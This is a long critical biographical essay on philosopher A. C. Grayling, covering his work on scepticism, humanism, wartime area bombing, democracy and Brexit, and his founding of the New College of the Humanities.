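# A. C. Grayling: philosopher, humanist and founder of the New College of the Humanities

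## Education, university posts and academic philosophy

Anthony Clifford Grayling (born 3 April 1949) is a British philosopher and the author of more than thirty books. He trained in the theory of knowledge and taught at universities in London and Oxford, but most of his readers know him for his newspaper columns, his books explaining philosophy to a general audience, and his long public advocacy of humanism. By humanism he means an ethics based on human reason and experience, without appeal to the supernatural. In 2011 he founded the New College of the Humanities (NCH), a private college in London that became Northeastern University London in 2022.

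### Degrees and posts

Grayling grew up in Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland (now Zambia and Malawi), where at fourteen he bought a history of philosophy at a Rotary Club fête and decided to make philosophy his vocation. In England he took a first degree at the University of Sussex. He applauded Sussex's aim of educating generalists, but he wanted to be a scholar. Michael North recounts in a profile for *Times Higher Education* from about 2002 that Grayling also started a degree in philosophy alone at the University of London, on the advice of the Sussex vice-chancellor, Asa Briggs. Grayling took that second degree as an external student. He then took an MA at Sussex and a doctorate at Magdalen College, Oxford, under P. F. Strawson and A. J. Ayer, two of the best-known British philosophers of the time. He completed the doctorate in 1981 with a thesis called "Epistemological Scepticism and Transcendental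 Arguments".

Grayling lectured at Bedford College, London, and at St Anne's College, Oxford, where he is still a supernumerary fellow. In 1991 he moved to Birkbeck, University of London, where he became a reader (the rank below professor) in 1998 and a professor in 2005. He resigned in June 2011 to set up the New College of the Humanities. From 1993 to 2001 he was also honorary secretary of the Aristotelian Society, a philosophical society in London.

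Much of Grayling's academic reputation comes from his textbooks. He wrote *An Introduction to Philosophical Logic* (1982) during his doctorate because he could not find the textbook he needed, and students came to call it the "Holy Grayling". He later edited two large volumes, *Philosophy: A Guide Through the Subject* (1995) and its 1998 sequel, for students on the single-subject London course he had once taken. When one contributor failed to deliver, Bernard Williams, a leading moral philosopher, wrote 20,000 words on ethics in two months instead.

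### What the sceptic asks

Philosophical scepticism is the challenge that nobody can justify their beliefs about the world. The usual examples are dreams, hallucinations and ordinary mistakes. Someone dreaming of sitting at a desk may have the same experience as someone awake at one, so the experience alone doesn't settle whether a person is awake. In *Scepticism and Justification*, Grayling reduces these cases to one pattern, in which a person has the best grounds for a belief that can still be false.

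Grayling's sceptic asks for a justification and gives reasons for asking. He does not claim that people know nothing, which would be self-defeating, since then nobody could know that either. Some quick replies fail against this form of scepticism. Gilbert Ryle, an earlier Oxford philosopher, argued that there can be no counterfeit coins without genuine ones, and that anyone who grasps the idea of error must likewise sometimes get things right. Grayling answers that the sceptic never said people are always wrong, but asks how, given that they sometimes make mistakes, anyone can rule out a mistake on this occasion. He also thinks certainty is the wrong thing to look for, because it is only a state of mind, and a gambler can feel certain about a horse that loses.

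One way to meet the challenge is a transcendental argument, which starts from something the sceptic has to grant, usually a fact about thought or experience, and works back to what makes that fact possible. Immanuel Kant supplied the model in the eighteenth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* lays out his reasoning as follows. People are aware of their thoughts and sensations as coming one after another. To be aware of that order, they must be aware of something that lasts from the earlier state to the later one. Introspection reveals no lasting self, and sensations do not last. So the lasting thing must be an object outside the mind.

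In *Russell's Transcendental Argument in 'An Essay on the Foundations of Geometry'*, Grayling simplifies the form of a transcendental argument further: there would be no A unless there were B; there is A; so there is B. He sees nothing logically unusual in this form, and he is surely right, but the difficulty is always in establishing the first premise.

### *The Refutation of Scepticism*

Grayling's 1985 book, which grew out of part of the thesis, applies this method to the belief in an external world. Alexander Nehamas, reviewing it for the London Review of Books, found three premises in it:

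1. The beliefs people form by perceiving things presuppose a further belief, that those things exist whether or not anyone perceives them. This further belief is basic to our conceptual scheme, the framework of ideas through which people think about the world.
2. There is only one conceptual scheme. Grayling relies here on the American philosopher Donald Davidson: anything that people could recognise as a conceptual scheme would have to include similar beliefs.
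3. A statement gets its meaning from the conditions under which a speaker can properly assert it, and not from the conditions under which it is true, which nobody may ever be able to discover. This is the "anti-realism" of Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher of language.

If all three hold, we can answer the sceptic by showing that belief in unperceived things is necessary for us, without also showing that the belief is true.

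A desk left unobserved overnight in a locked study illustrates the first premise. Its owner saw it at midnight, and at nine she will sit down and think "my desk". Strawson had argued in *Individuals* (1959) that people who think of the world as one system of things in space and time must be able to identify a thing again after a gap in observation. The owner does this at nine, and it makes sense only if the desk existed through the hours between. If desks stopped existing when unobserved, she would meet a new one every morning, however much it resembled the last. So a sceptic who asks whether *that desk* is still in the study has already relied on the belief she means to question.

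The second premise answers the objection that other creatures might have an equally good scheme in which desks exist only while someone observes them. On Davidson's view, unless most of what such creatures said agreed with our own beliefs, nobody could interpret it as talk about desks, or as expressing a scheme at all. The third premise answers a sceptic who accepts all this but still asks whether the desk is *really* there at three o'clock. "The desk is in the study" gets its meaning from the circumstances that entitle someone to assert it: she saw the desk at midnight, she locked the door, and desks do not move by themselves. Given those circumstances, the sceptic has no further, undetectable fact to ask about.

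### Stroud's objection and Grayling's reply

By 1985 this kind of argument already had a famous critic in Barry Stroud, who had pointed out in a 1968 article that the sceptic can accept nearly all of it. Perhaps the owner must *believe* that her desk lasts through the night in order to think about desks at all, but it does not follow that the desk lasts. Stroud argued that getting from the belief to the fact requires either verificationism (a sentence has meaning only if people can determine whether it is true or false) or idealism (there is no gap between how things are and how they appear). Either doctrine would answer the sceptic by itself, making the transcendental argument unnecessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this dilemma largely ended the enthusiasm that Strawson's books had aroused.

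Grayling's third premise puts him very close to verificationism. Nehamas describes Dummett's position as a weak verificationism, and a reader who accepts that position may well wonder why the other two premises are needed. The book seems most open to objection here.

Grayling answers Stroud directly in *Scepticism and Justification*, where he calls the beliefs in question "undischargeable assumptions of our conceptual scheme". The term comes from logic, where one can assume something for the sake of argument in a proof and later discharge it, so that the conclusion no longer depends on it. In Grayling's view, nobody can discharge the assumption that things persist unobserved. He leaves open whether it is literally true, and argues that it can justify particular beliefs whether or not it is.

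The owner justifies her belief that the desk is in the study by deducing it from her evidence (she saw it there at midnight), generalisations about desks (they stay put in normal conditions), and the background assumption that the world consists of law-governed things that persist when nobody observes them. She may still be wrong, because conditions are not always normal and a burglar may have taken the desk. But she has given a full justification, and Grayling thinks the sceptic must accept it at that level. The sceptic can still question the scheme as a whole. If other schemes are possible, her belief is justified only relative to this one, so Grayling concludes that the last remaining sceptic is a relativist.

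The argument then depends entirely on the second premise, which there are reasons to doubt. The philosopher Stephan Körner argued that nobody can show a conceptual scheme to be the only possible one, since others might serve as well, including some that people cannot imagine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* treats this as a separate objection from Stroud's. Grayling also cannot easily rely on Davidson, whose case against alternative schemes depends on a "principle of charity", which tells an interpreter to take speakers as mostly right. Grayling himself calls that principle questionable beyond its use as a rule of thumb, in an essay that Alexander Miller discusses in his 2008 review of *Truth, Meaning and Realism*.

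Grayling calls his remarks schematic and says that a full answer to scepticism still needs an argument that any alternative scheme could only be a variant of ours. So by his own account the refutation is conditional, which is close to what Nehamas had said of the 1985 book. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge defender of common sense, thought that sceptical arguments always depend on some premise less certain than the belief they attack. Nehamas applied the same objection to Grayling, saying that his argument against the sceptic also depends on highly controversial philosophical views. The objection seems fair, since most people are much more certain that their desks exist than that Dummett's theory of meaning is true.

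Other reviewers were kinder. A short 1987 notice in *Idealistic Studies* called the book an "illuminating and insightful analysis" of one variety of scepticism. Later work on transcendental arguments has moved roughly in Grayling's direction, since most philosophers who still use them now settle for conclusions about what people must believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites his 1985 book on this point, alongside Strawson's from the same year. Robert Stern (2007), in *Transcendental Arguments*, rejects Stroud's claim to have shown that all such arguments must be modest in this way. He recommends modesty anyway, because he thinks the evidence of the senses supports conclusions about the world itself just as well as a transcendental argument would. Stern had earlier suggested that modest arguments work best against a sceptic who asks for justification but does not insist on certainty, which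 is the kind of sceptic Grayling describes. Grayling's talk of undischargeable assumptions still leaves open whether a belief that people cannot give up is evidence about the world or only about their own limitations.

Grayling returned to scepticism in *Scepticism and the Possibility of Knowledge* (2008), which pairs George Berkeley with Bertrand Russell, and W. V. Quine with Ludwig Wittgenstein. He finds their strategies against scepticism "not so much incorrect as incomplete". In *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty*, he finds a two-part answer to scepticism in Wittgenstein's last notebooks: beliefs belong to a system, and the system rests on foundations. This is recognisably Grayling's own position, though he complains that Wittgenstein kept confusing the foundational propositions with ordinary contingent ones.

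### *Truth, Meaning and Realism*

The other late academic book, *Truth, Meaning and Realism* (2007), collects ten essays, most of them apparently from the 1980s. Its central proposal is that realism is a thesis about knowledge, that the things people talk about exist independently of anyone's knowing about them. Philosophers had usually taken realism as a thesis about what exists or, following Dummett, about what makes statements true. Grayling would use the word only in disputes about the external world, and not, for instance, in ethics. Miller finds the argument for this restriction unconvincing because it depends on an uncharitable reading of one passage in Dummett.

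Miller objects more sharply to another essay, in which Grayling responds to the American philosopher Hilary Putnam. Putnam had imagined a "twin earth" where the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He concluded that the meaning of "water" depends partly on what is in the speaker's surroundings. Grayling replies that it depends on the best theories of water that the speaker's community holds. Miller asks about a tenth-century English peasant who calls a sample of XYZ "water". The peasant is wrong, but clearly not because of any theory current in England at the time. As Miller presents it, the essay does not deal with this case, and it is hard to see how Grayling could do so without conceding most of Putnam's point.

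Miller was even harsher about the volume as a whole. He thought Grayling should have updated the essays and put them through peer review at journals first. He also found the prose an example of the worst habits of 1980s Oxford, an odd criticism of a writer known for clarity. Grayling had partly anticipated the other criticisms in his preface, where he calls the essays exploratory and says that too many gifted colleagues publish too little for fear of leaving small flaws.

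### Journalism and his standing among philosophers

Between 1999 and 2002 Grayling wrote a weekly column for *The Guardian*, "The Last Word", which he reworked into the first of his popular books. He sat on the Booker Prize jury in 2003 and chaired it in 2014. In 2017 he received a CBE for services to philosophy.

When North wrote his profile, Grayling was 53 and still a reader at Birkbeck, and his fellow philosophers were divided about him. Arif Ahmed, at Cambridge, said that he had advanced everybody's understanding of logic and its connection with realism, compared him to Russell, and suggested that his critics might be jealous or snobbish about popular work. Nick Zangwill, at Oxford, said that Grayling had "somehow got in with the media" and that his work was "of minor importance, even by national standards". Grayling told North that *The Observer* had once ranked the five leading philosophy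 books and that he had written two of them. His colleagues said nothing about this, which he took to mean that perhaps they should give him more students. He blamed the professionalisation of philosophy, saying that philosophers make their work more technical as they grow more afraid of each other's judgement.

A few remarks in a magazine profile are weak evidence of a scholar's standing, and Zangwill gives no reasons there for his verdict. The exchange with Adrian Moore, another Oxford philosopher, is more informative. Grayling had said that he had a solution to the old problem of how the mind relates to the world but had not found time to write it down, and that it might die with him. Moore answered that anyone with an idea about something so fundamental would make sure to write it down, and that two years was not long to spend on it. Grayling published two technical books within about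 the next six years, but one consists largely of essays from the 1980s and the other develops the themes of his thesis, so it is doubtful whether either contains the solution he had in mind.

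## His books on humanism, war and democracy

Grayling's popular books start from how one should live, which he calls the great Socratic question, and go on to public questions such as who should sit in a legislature and whom an air force may bomb.

### Three debates about religion

Grayling thinks that arguments about religion usually run three questions together, and he has a different label for himself on each:

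- What exists? He thinks the universe contains no gods or other supernatural agents, which makes him an atheist.
- What does ethics rest on? In a purely natural world people have to work out what is right for themselves, from their best understanding of human nature. This makes him a humanist.
- What place should religious bodies have in public life? The same place as trade unions, he says. They may exist and have their say, but they have no greater claim to a hearing than any other interest group. This makes him a secularist.

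Someone can agree with him on one question and not the others, such as a devout Baptist who is a secularist or an atheist who is fond of an established church.

Twenty-six Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, because of the office they hold. On Grayling's view they should not have these seats, since the Church may lobby for or against a bill as a union may, but no union has reserved seats. This argument doesn't depend on whether God exists, and a Methodist or a Muslim could make the same complaint. Defenders of the bishops say that they bring moral experience to the chamber, but a prime minister can already nominate an individual bishop for a life peerage on those grounds, as with a retired union leader.

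Elsewhere Grayling separates the debates less cleanly. He complains that religions have an influence out of proportion to their number of adherents and their intrinsic merits. Anyone can check the number of adherents, but judging the merits means taking a side in the first two debates, where believers will disagree with him. He also expects progress in those two debates to weaken religion's hold on public life. In an interview with Jacobsen, *Humanism, Dennett, and AI*, he counted the growing argument over the bishops among the long-term results of a more secular society. He may well be right about the history, but a secularist who wants religious allies would do better to argue only from the number of adherents.

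Grayling is also a vice-president of Humanists UK and a patron of My Death, My Decision, which campaigns for legal assisted dying.

### *The Good Book* and *The God Argument*

*The Good Book* (2011) is a secular anthology in the form of a Bible. Grayling edited passages from non-religious writers of Greece, Rome, China, India, the Arab world and modern Europe and combined them without naming the authors, much as the Bible's editors had done. Its fourteen books have titles such as Genesis, Lamentations and Acts, and are divided into short chapters and numbered verses. The last book offers ten injunctions in place of the Ten Commandments, starting with "Love well" and ending with "Be courageous".

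Terry Waite, the former Church of England envoy, praised *The Good Book* as a source of inspiration and wisdom. Christopher Hart in *The Sunday Times* called it "a molehill at the foot of Everest" compared with the Bible, and David Sexton in the *Evening Standard* found it boring and nauseating. Grayling said that some of the reviews had been "hysterically hostile". R. J. Snell, in the religious journal *First Things*, was more perceptive. He thought that Grayling ignored religion more than he attacked it, and that the book contained the reflections of a decent, well-educated, middle-aged man. One of the book's ten injunctions is "Think for yourself", which is hard to reconcile with leaving out the authors' names, since a reader who doubts a verse cannot easily look up the argument it came from.

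The first half of *The God Argument* (2013) criticises the arguments for God's existence, including the ontological argument, which tries to derive God's existence from the idea of God alone. The second half offers humanism, an ethics based on reason and human experience, as an alternative to religion. Grayling said he had written the first half "thoroughly and calmly", but *The Telegraph* ran Tom Payne's review under a headline calling the book "smug, glib and lamentable".

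A better objection is that this description of humanism includes many religious believers. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas held that people could discover much of morality by reasoning about human nature, without scripture. If Aquinas counts as a humanist to that extent, humanism is not really an alternative to religion. Grayling can exclude him by adding to the description that there is no God, but then the second half of the book depends on the first, and the first two debates are less separate than he suggests.

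### *Among the Dead Cities*

In the Second World War the British and American air forces burned whole cities through "area bombing", in which crews aimed at a built-up district rather than a particular factory or railway yard inside it. *Among the Dead Cities* (2006) examines whether this was wrong. Its central case is Operation Gomorrah, the attack on Hamburg in July 1943, which killed some 46,000 civilians.

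Grayling accepts that the Allies were fighting a just war, and he says that nothing they did was close to the Holocaust in scale. His complaint is about their methods. Just-war theory, the long tradition of thought about when and how states may fight, treats these as separate matters, so a country can fight a just war unjustly. Mahon, in *Looking back*, a philosopher's review of the book, sets out the case in roughly these steps:

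1. A just act of war must be necessary for winning. Area bombing was not, because the Allies had an alternative. American attacks on German oil did serious damage to the war effort and killed far fewer civilians.
2. The harm must be in proportion to the military gain. Even if Hiroshima and Nagasaki contained military targets, using an atom bomb on them was like "chopping off a man's head to cure his toothache".
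3. Soldiers may not aim at civilians. Some people in any city make weapons, but most are children, the old, the sick and others who are innocent in the exact sense of the word. Attacking them is wrong even if it helps to bring victory.

Grayling calls the bombing a "moral crime". In *Bombing Civilians*, a Three Monkeys Online interview about the book, he explained that he avoids "war crime" because the term technically takes its meaning from the Nuremberg Principles of 1945. He thinks later treaties show that states would now regard area bombing as a war crime.

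Reviewers disagree about how absolute the third step is. Mahon takes Grayling to rule out area bombing in all circumstances, but Schwarz (2006), in *Fire From the Sky*, a review for *The Atlantic*, takes him to concede that it would have been justified if it had significantly helped to defeat Germany. If Mahon is right, Grayling has to deal with cases like the one Mahon describes, in which an enemy has destroyed one city with an atom bomb and intends to wipe out the whole country unless it retaliates in kind. Schwarz's reading allows Grayling to make exceptions for such emergencies, but it also makes his verdict depend on military history.

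Schwarz admits that the emergency defence does not fit the actual war very well. Britain lacked the aircraft for heavy area bombing when it was fighting alone and might have lost. By the time it had them, the Soviet Union and the United States were fighting too.

Historians were divided about the rest. John Charmley, in *The Guardian*, thought that Grayling had anticipated the likely criticisms, and wanted senior politicians to read books like this one. David Cesarani was much less impressed. In his review for *The Independent*, *Among the Dead Cities, by A C Grayling*, he pointed out that the bombing kept 10,000 anti-aircraft guns, which could also destroy tanks, inside Germany, along with a million people in gun crews and emergency services. Grayling argues in the book that precision raids would have tied down the same resources, but Cesarani replied that the Allies could not carry out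 such raids for a crucial period. The American air force lost so many aircraft in daylight raids in mid-1943 that it stopped them until long-range escort fighters arrived in early 1944. If the RAF had done the same, hardly any bombs would have fallen on Germany in that time, and Hitler could have sent the guns to the front.

Schwarz adds that defending fewer targets takes fewer guns. He quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who wrote that the air war had opened a second front long before the Normandy landings, because bombers might appear over any large city at any time.

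Cesarani and Schwarz seem to me to be right that Grayling underrates what the bombing achieved in 1943. But

 some military value does not by itself justify killing 46,000 people in one city, and the objection loses force once the escort fighters arrive. Bomber Command did its heaviest area bombing after that. Grayling told Three Monkeys Online that in the last six months of the war Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, refused his superior's pleas to concentrate on German energy supplies and threatened to resign. Schwarz himself calls the bombing of those months "a very poor policy". Grayling's verdict is therefore much safer for Dresden in February 1945 than for Hamburg in 1943.

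Schwarz also accuses Grayling of hindsight. After Hamburg, Speer told Hitler that six more such raids would halt armaments production, so Harris's hopes were not absurd at the time. According to History News Network's *Philosopher writes history book questioning WW II bombing of civilians*, when someone at a festival asked Grayling about judging the past by present standards, he cited the Greek historian Thucydides. The Athenians had debated whether to massacre the people of Mytilene, so qualms about killing non-combatants are not new. This is a good answer about moral standards, but Schwarz's complaint is mainly about what the commanders could have known.

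The journalist Christopher Hitchens, who debated the book with Grayling in Washington, especially disliked its conclusions that the bombing was the same in principle as the attacks of 11 September 2001 and that airmen should have refused to take part. Grayling replied that both campaigns massacred some civilians to terrorise the rest, and that a declaration of war does not change this. He says the airmen should have refused in an ideal world, but he blames the planners, not the crews.

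Hitchens's review, *Scorched Earth* in the Washington Examiner, also raises the case of Victor Klemperer, a diarist of Jewish descent who was awaiting deportation from Dresden. He escaped when the firestorm broke Nazi authority there. Hitchens argues that the Nazis could still have sent the last transports after a precise attack on the railheads, though a successful attack would presumably have stopped the trains.

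Grayling sometimes overstates his case. In *Why 'Bomber' Harris was wrong in every way*, he says flatly that bombing doesn't work, but his argument from necessity requires that the attacks on oil did work.

### What representatives are for

*Democracy and Its Crisis* (2017) begins with Plato's warning that democracy decays into mob rule, after which exhausted citizens welcome a tyrant. Grayling takes the warning seriously. He describes a dilemma, because the people ought to be the source of political authority but demagogues can easily capture a crowd.

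His solution relies on two rights, which he explained in a New York talk, Carnegie Council's *Democracy and Its Crisis, with A. C. Grayling* (2017). Citizens have a right to a voice because they live under the laws, whatever their education or property. They also have a right to "good enough" government, because without it they cannot rely on any of their other rights. Representative institutions are meant to turn the voice of citizens into good enough government. Unlike delegates, who would only report what their constituents already thought, representatives are sent to find out the facts, listen to the arguments and use their own judgement, and voters can dismiss them at the next election.

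Grayling thinks party discipline has corrupted this arrangement in Britain. He accuses the whips, who manage each party's votes in Parliament, of using "blackmail, bullying, and bribery". His main example is the 2017 bill to begin leaving the European Union, which many MPs supported on party orders while saying it was against their judgement and conscience.

He also blames covert advertising, and says the data company Cambridge Analytica helped secure the Leave vote. This part of the book's case now looks weak, because in 2020 the UK's Information Commissioner reported that the company had not been involved in the referendum campaign beyond some early enquiries. In *Democracy and Its Crisis*, a student's report of Grayling's lecture at the London School of Economics, Sriganesh (2017) had already questioned how many votes such targeting could change.

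### The 2016 referendum

Grayling's *Parliament, the Nation, and Brexit* (2016), published within a month of the Brexit referendum, argued that the result gave the government no mandate to leave the EU. The referendum was advisory. Leave won 51.9% of the vote on a 72% turnout, so only 37% of the electorate had backed it, and he thought such a large constitutional change should need a two-thirds majority. The referendum excluded people with a direct interest in the result, including sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds and Britons who had lived abroad for many years. Voters can replace a bad government within five years, but they cannot reverse a referendum for at least a generation. Since 76% of MPs had favoured staying, he concluded that they had a democratic duty to keep Britain in the EU.

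These arguments vary in quality. Grayling was right that the vote was not legally binding. The 37% figure is weaker evidence than he thinks, because the Conservatives had won the 2015 election with the votes of about a quarter of the electorate. He is also wrong that every other mature democracy requires a supermajority for a binding referendum, since Ireland amends its constitution by a simple majority of votes cast. His point about recall is the strongest, because it explains why a referendum might need safeguards that an ordinary election does not.

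Sriganesh raises the practical objection that politicians had repeatedly told the public the referendum would decide the matter, and an MP whose constituents had voted Leave could hardly defy them. Under Grayling's theory, the MP should defy them anyway and answer for it at the next election. But voters can also hold an MP to account for a promise to respect the result, and Grayling's theory gives that promise little weight.

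Giles Fraser, a priest and *Guardian* columnist, accused Grayling of objecting to the wrong sort of voter and called the book "highbrow sneering at the politics of ordinary people". In an interview with Kimblin, *The paradox of liberalism is that it tolerates intolerant views*, Grayling called the criticism "incredibly silly". He said he had been defending every citizen's right to a voice, regardless of property or education.

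The book does defend that right, and Grayling wants to extend the vote to sixteen-year-olds and make voting compulsory. But Fraser has a point about how Grayling treats voters who disagreed with him. In the 2016 essay, Grayling describes the Leave side as "mere demagoguery and sentiment", much of it close to racism, and says that Remainers had to argue a rational case against a non-rational one. People who voted Leave because they wanted laws made closer to home would not recognise themselves in this. When a questioner in New York described friends who had voted for that reason, Grayling answered that arguments about sovereignty were mostly distortions spread by the tabloid press.

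Grayling campaigned against Brexit in articles, speeches and street protests. In *Once we've stopped Brexit, the real work starts*, he predicted with "ever-increasing confidence" that it would be stopped. Britain left in January 2020, and he later told Jacobsen that he was still working to reverse it.

### Proportional representation and *The Good State*

In *The Good State* (2020), Grayling sets out the principles on which a democracy should run. He argues for a written constitution, a better balance of power between government and Parliament, and proportional representation, in which a party's share of seats follows its share of votes.

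Britain elects the House of Commons by first past the post, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. Grayling likes to illustrate the problem with a district of a hundred voters and ten candidates. If eight candidates get ten votes each, one gets nine and one gets eleven, the candidate with eleven wins, although 89 people voted for someone else. He thinks every vote should have equal weight, and that a government should combine interests from across society instead of serving one party.

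In *Would Brexit have panned out differently under PR?*, Grayling argues that Brexit would almost certainly not have happened under proportional representation. He starts from the fact that first past the post tends to produce two main parties. Elsewhere he describes Brexit as the work of a right-wing faction that could never have won a general election as a separate party.

The election results only partly support this claim. In 2015 the Conservatives and the UK Independence Party, which both wanted a referendum, together took just under half the vote, so a proportional parliament might well have called one. The claim is stronger for the 2019 election. The Conservatives won a large majority of seats with about 44% of the vote, while parties that wanted a second referendum or opposed Brexit outright took slightly more than half. People might have voted differently under another system.

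Proportional representation could also work against Grayling's other aim of reducing parties' control over MPs. Where voters choose between fixed party lists, party managers decide who is near the top, so an MP who rebels can easily lose their seat. Systems that let voters rank individual candidates reduce this problem.

### *Discriminations*

The title of Grayling's 2025 book on the culture wars, *Discriminations*, refers both to prejudice against groups of people and to the drawing of careful distinctions, such as that between rights and interests. According to The Irish Times (2025), he proposes that all sides respect human rights and commit themselves to reasoned debate. He discussed the book, "wokeness", gender and the philosopher's role in public life in Sharp's *Can there be peace in the culture wars?* (2025), a video interview for *The Freethinker* that April.

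Grayling supports the aims of "woke" activists, which he takes to be opposing discrimination based on race, sex, disability, class and the like. The ethicist Hugh Breakey, in Rationale's *Can we find common ground between moderate leftists and 'wokists'?*, says that Grayling sees the dispute between moderates and activists as mainly about means. The key idea is "othering", or treating people as outsiders who are owed less consideration. It explains what is wrong with racism and sexism, and gives Grayling a principled reason to oppose activists' more intolerant tactics.

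Grayling has consistently defended free speech. In 2006 he condemned Austria's imprisonment of David Irving for Holocaust denial, although he rejected Irving's views, and said the remedy for bad free speech was better free speech.

The journalist Nick Cohen (2025), in *Defending wokeness, while opposing cancel culture*, grants that only a bigot could object to wokeness as Grayling defines it, but says he has seen friends and colleagues driven from their jobs. The Irish Times reviewer, in a passage quoted by a reader on Goodreads, objects that rights, debate and freedom have been widespread ideas for a century, and that returning to them is "insufficient" when authoritarian populists also claim to champion free speech. Grayling could fairly answer that people often profess these principles without following them, but he would then need to explain how to persuade people to follow them when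 they gain by breaking them.

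## The New College of the Humanities and how it became Northeastern University London

NCH started as a small college in Bloomsbury that taught philosophy, history and a few related subjects. It is now called Northeastern University London and belongs to an American university. It teaches computing as well as the humanities, and has more visiting students from its parent university than degree students of its own.

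### The plan and the money

Grayling and the financier Peter Hall formed the company in July 2010 as Grayling Hall Limited. Grayling launched the college publicly in June 2011, and the first students arrived in September 2012.

Private higher education already existed in Britain, where the University of Buckingham had held a royal charter since 1983, but NCH's price was new. It would charge £18,000 a year, when publicly funded universities could charge no more than £9,000. According to Times Higher Education's *Top names, top whack* (2011), students would have one-to-one tutorials, 12 or 13 hours of teaching a week, and better than one teacher for every ten students. They would take a degree in law, economics, history, philosophy or English literature. Everyone would also study logic and critical thinking, science literacy, applied ethics, and practical skills such as financial literacy.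 The college advertised fourteen well-known professors, including Richard Dawkins, Peter Singer and Niall Ferguson.

About 30 investors, including Grayling and most of the professors, put almost £10 million into the college. City A.M.'s *New private university in £10m placing* reported that a family trust held the largest stake, 35%, and that the money would cover running costs for two years. The college planned to break even in its third year.

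At first NCH was a for-profit company with a separate charity for scholarships. By 2012 Grayling was describing three bodies to New Humanist: a not-for-profit college, a scholarship trust, and a service company owned by the investors. The service company would provide catering, cleaning and administration, return any profit on that work to the college, and make its money from contracts with other institutions. The bodies may have been less separate than this suggests, because later accounts list the college as a wholly owned subsidiary of the original Grayling Hall company, which by then had another name.

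NCH could not award its own degrees until 2020. It first prepared students for University of London exams, and later designed degrees that an outside university validated (approved and awarded).

| From | Who awarded the degrees |
| --- | --- |
| 2012 | University of London, through its International Programmes |
| 2015 | Southampton Solent University, for new undergraduate degrees |
| 2016 | Swansea University, for master's degrees |
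| 2020 | The college itself |

### "Odious"

The launch came a few months after students had protested against the tripling of fees, and the reaction was furious. The critic Terry Eagleton called the college "odious". Protesters heckled Grayling at a London bookshop and let off a smoke bomb. Grayling had been about to become president of the British Humanist Association, but stepped aside when some members threatened to leave.

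The most serious objection was that a for-profit college would undermine public universities. More than thirty of Grayling's former colleagues at Birkbeck accused him in a letter to *The Guardian* of helping the government turn education into a market. In openDemocracy's *New College disaster and the challenge of A.C. Grayling*, Anthony Barnett warned that, whatever the founders intended, the investors could sell their shares, and a buyer who had paid a high price would want a high return. Even Terence Kealey, who ran Buckingham and wanted all universities to give up state funding, disliked the plan. He told Lawson, in *A private sector Oxbridge*, that the great American humanities colleges were charities.

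Grayling, who calls himself a man of the left, replied that he would prefer public funding too. He thinks taxes should pay for universities and students should attend free, because society is investing in itself. But when the Labour government introduced top-up fees, he concluded that politicians of all parties were abandoning this idea. The coalition government was now ending the teaching subsidy for the humanities altogether. His alternative was the model of Yale and Princeton, in which rich families pay high fees and donations support students who can't afford them. He called this a "good communist" principle.

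It is consistent to want taxpayers to fund universities and to build something else when they won't. Barnett replied that Grayling should have joined the campaign against the cuts, because opening a for-profit college at that moment meant taking the government's side. His point about timing is fair, but a college with a few dozen students probably did little damage to the public system.

Grayling was less convincing about profit. He told *New Humanist* that other universities also have profitable companies, such as one at University College London that makes compression socks. But a university can spend its share of such profits on teaching and research, while NCH's investors hoped to keep theirs. The Yale model also needs a large endowment. In 2012 the scholarship trust had £250,000, which would have paid the full fees of fewer than five students for three years. The trust later passed its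 remaining assets to the college for hardship grants, and £21,000 of this money was left in June 2025.

### Who would teach, and what

Critics also doubted that the famous professors would do much teaching. Linda Colley and David Cannadine, both historians at Princeton, had each agreed to lecture for one hour a year. Dawkins wrote on his website that the college was Grayling's "brainchild", not his own. In *If you're an egalitarian*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Daniel (2011) noted that none of the famous professors had given up their existing jobs and that the college's website described the ordinary teaching staff as "to be recruited".

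Grayling replied that full-time staff would do most of the teaching, and that a well-known academic would lecture every day of the academic year. If the year had about 120 teaching days, the fourteen professors would have needed to give eight or nine lectures each, so he would have had to find many other speakers. By 2012 he was calling the big names "the icing on the cake". The critics were right about this, and the college was to blame because its advertising described the fourteen as founders. But the weekly one-to-one tutorials never depended on the professors, and *New Humanist* reported that even the college's harshest critics thought the tutorials met a real need.

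The third complaint was about the syllabus. Anyone in the world could take the same University of London degree for far less. In Times Higher Education's *Grayling's plans for tutorials with the stars receive poor notices* (2011), the head of a state school in Norfolk said she hoped to offer such degrees for £7,500 in total, against £54,000 at NCH. London academics were also angry to find their course descriptions on the NCH website. Nick Lowe, a classicist at Royal Holloway, showed Barnett one that he said he had written.

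Grayling answered that NCH was preparing students for University of London exams, so it had to use the university's syllabus. He said that NCH added about a quarter more content, and that what mattered about a degree was "how it is taught and who it is taught by". This answers the charge of plagiarism well, though the website should have said where the descriptions came from. It only partly answers the objection to the price, because it leaves open whether the tutorials and extra courses were worth another £46,500.

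Grayling thought the first results settled the matter. In *Campus close-up*, published in Times Higher Education shortly before the first students graduated in 2015, he said they were averaging at least one degree class higher than others on the London programme. But NCH asked for three A grades at A level and interviewed applicants, while many students on the London programme study alone and at a distance. The comparison cannot separate the effect of teaching from that of selection, and Grayling credited both.

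### The case for the college

Supporters thought Britain had too few places for very able students. Grayling said that when he was an admissions tutor at St Anne's, Oxford was turning away twelve good interviewees for each one it accepted. He also pointed out that 10,000 British students had gone to the United States. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, welcomed a college for Oxbridge's rejects, and *The Times* argued that higher education had been a closed shop for too long. Barnett, despite his objections, admired Grayling for acting while other academics only fretted.

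Baroness Blackstone, a former Labour education minister, predicted that NCH would be "an institution for the very rich, a few people with bursaries and overseas ...". The first offers partly supported her prediction. The Independent's *State schools miss out on Grayling's 'elite' university* reported that 22% went to state-school pupils, compared with just under 60% at Britain's most selective universities. Grayling called this bad news but thought it should be corrected in schools, not universities. NCH did offer full or partial scholarships to more than a third of its students, many more than the "few" Blackstone had predicted.

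### What happened to the predictions

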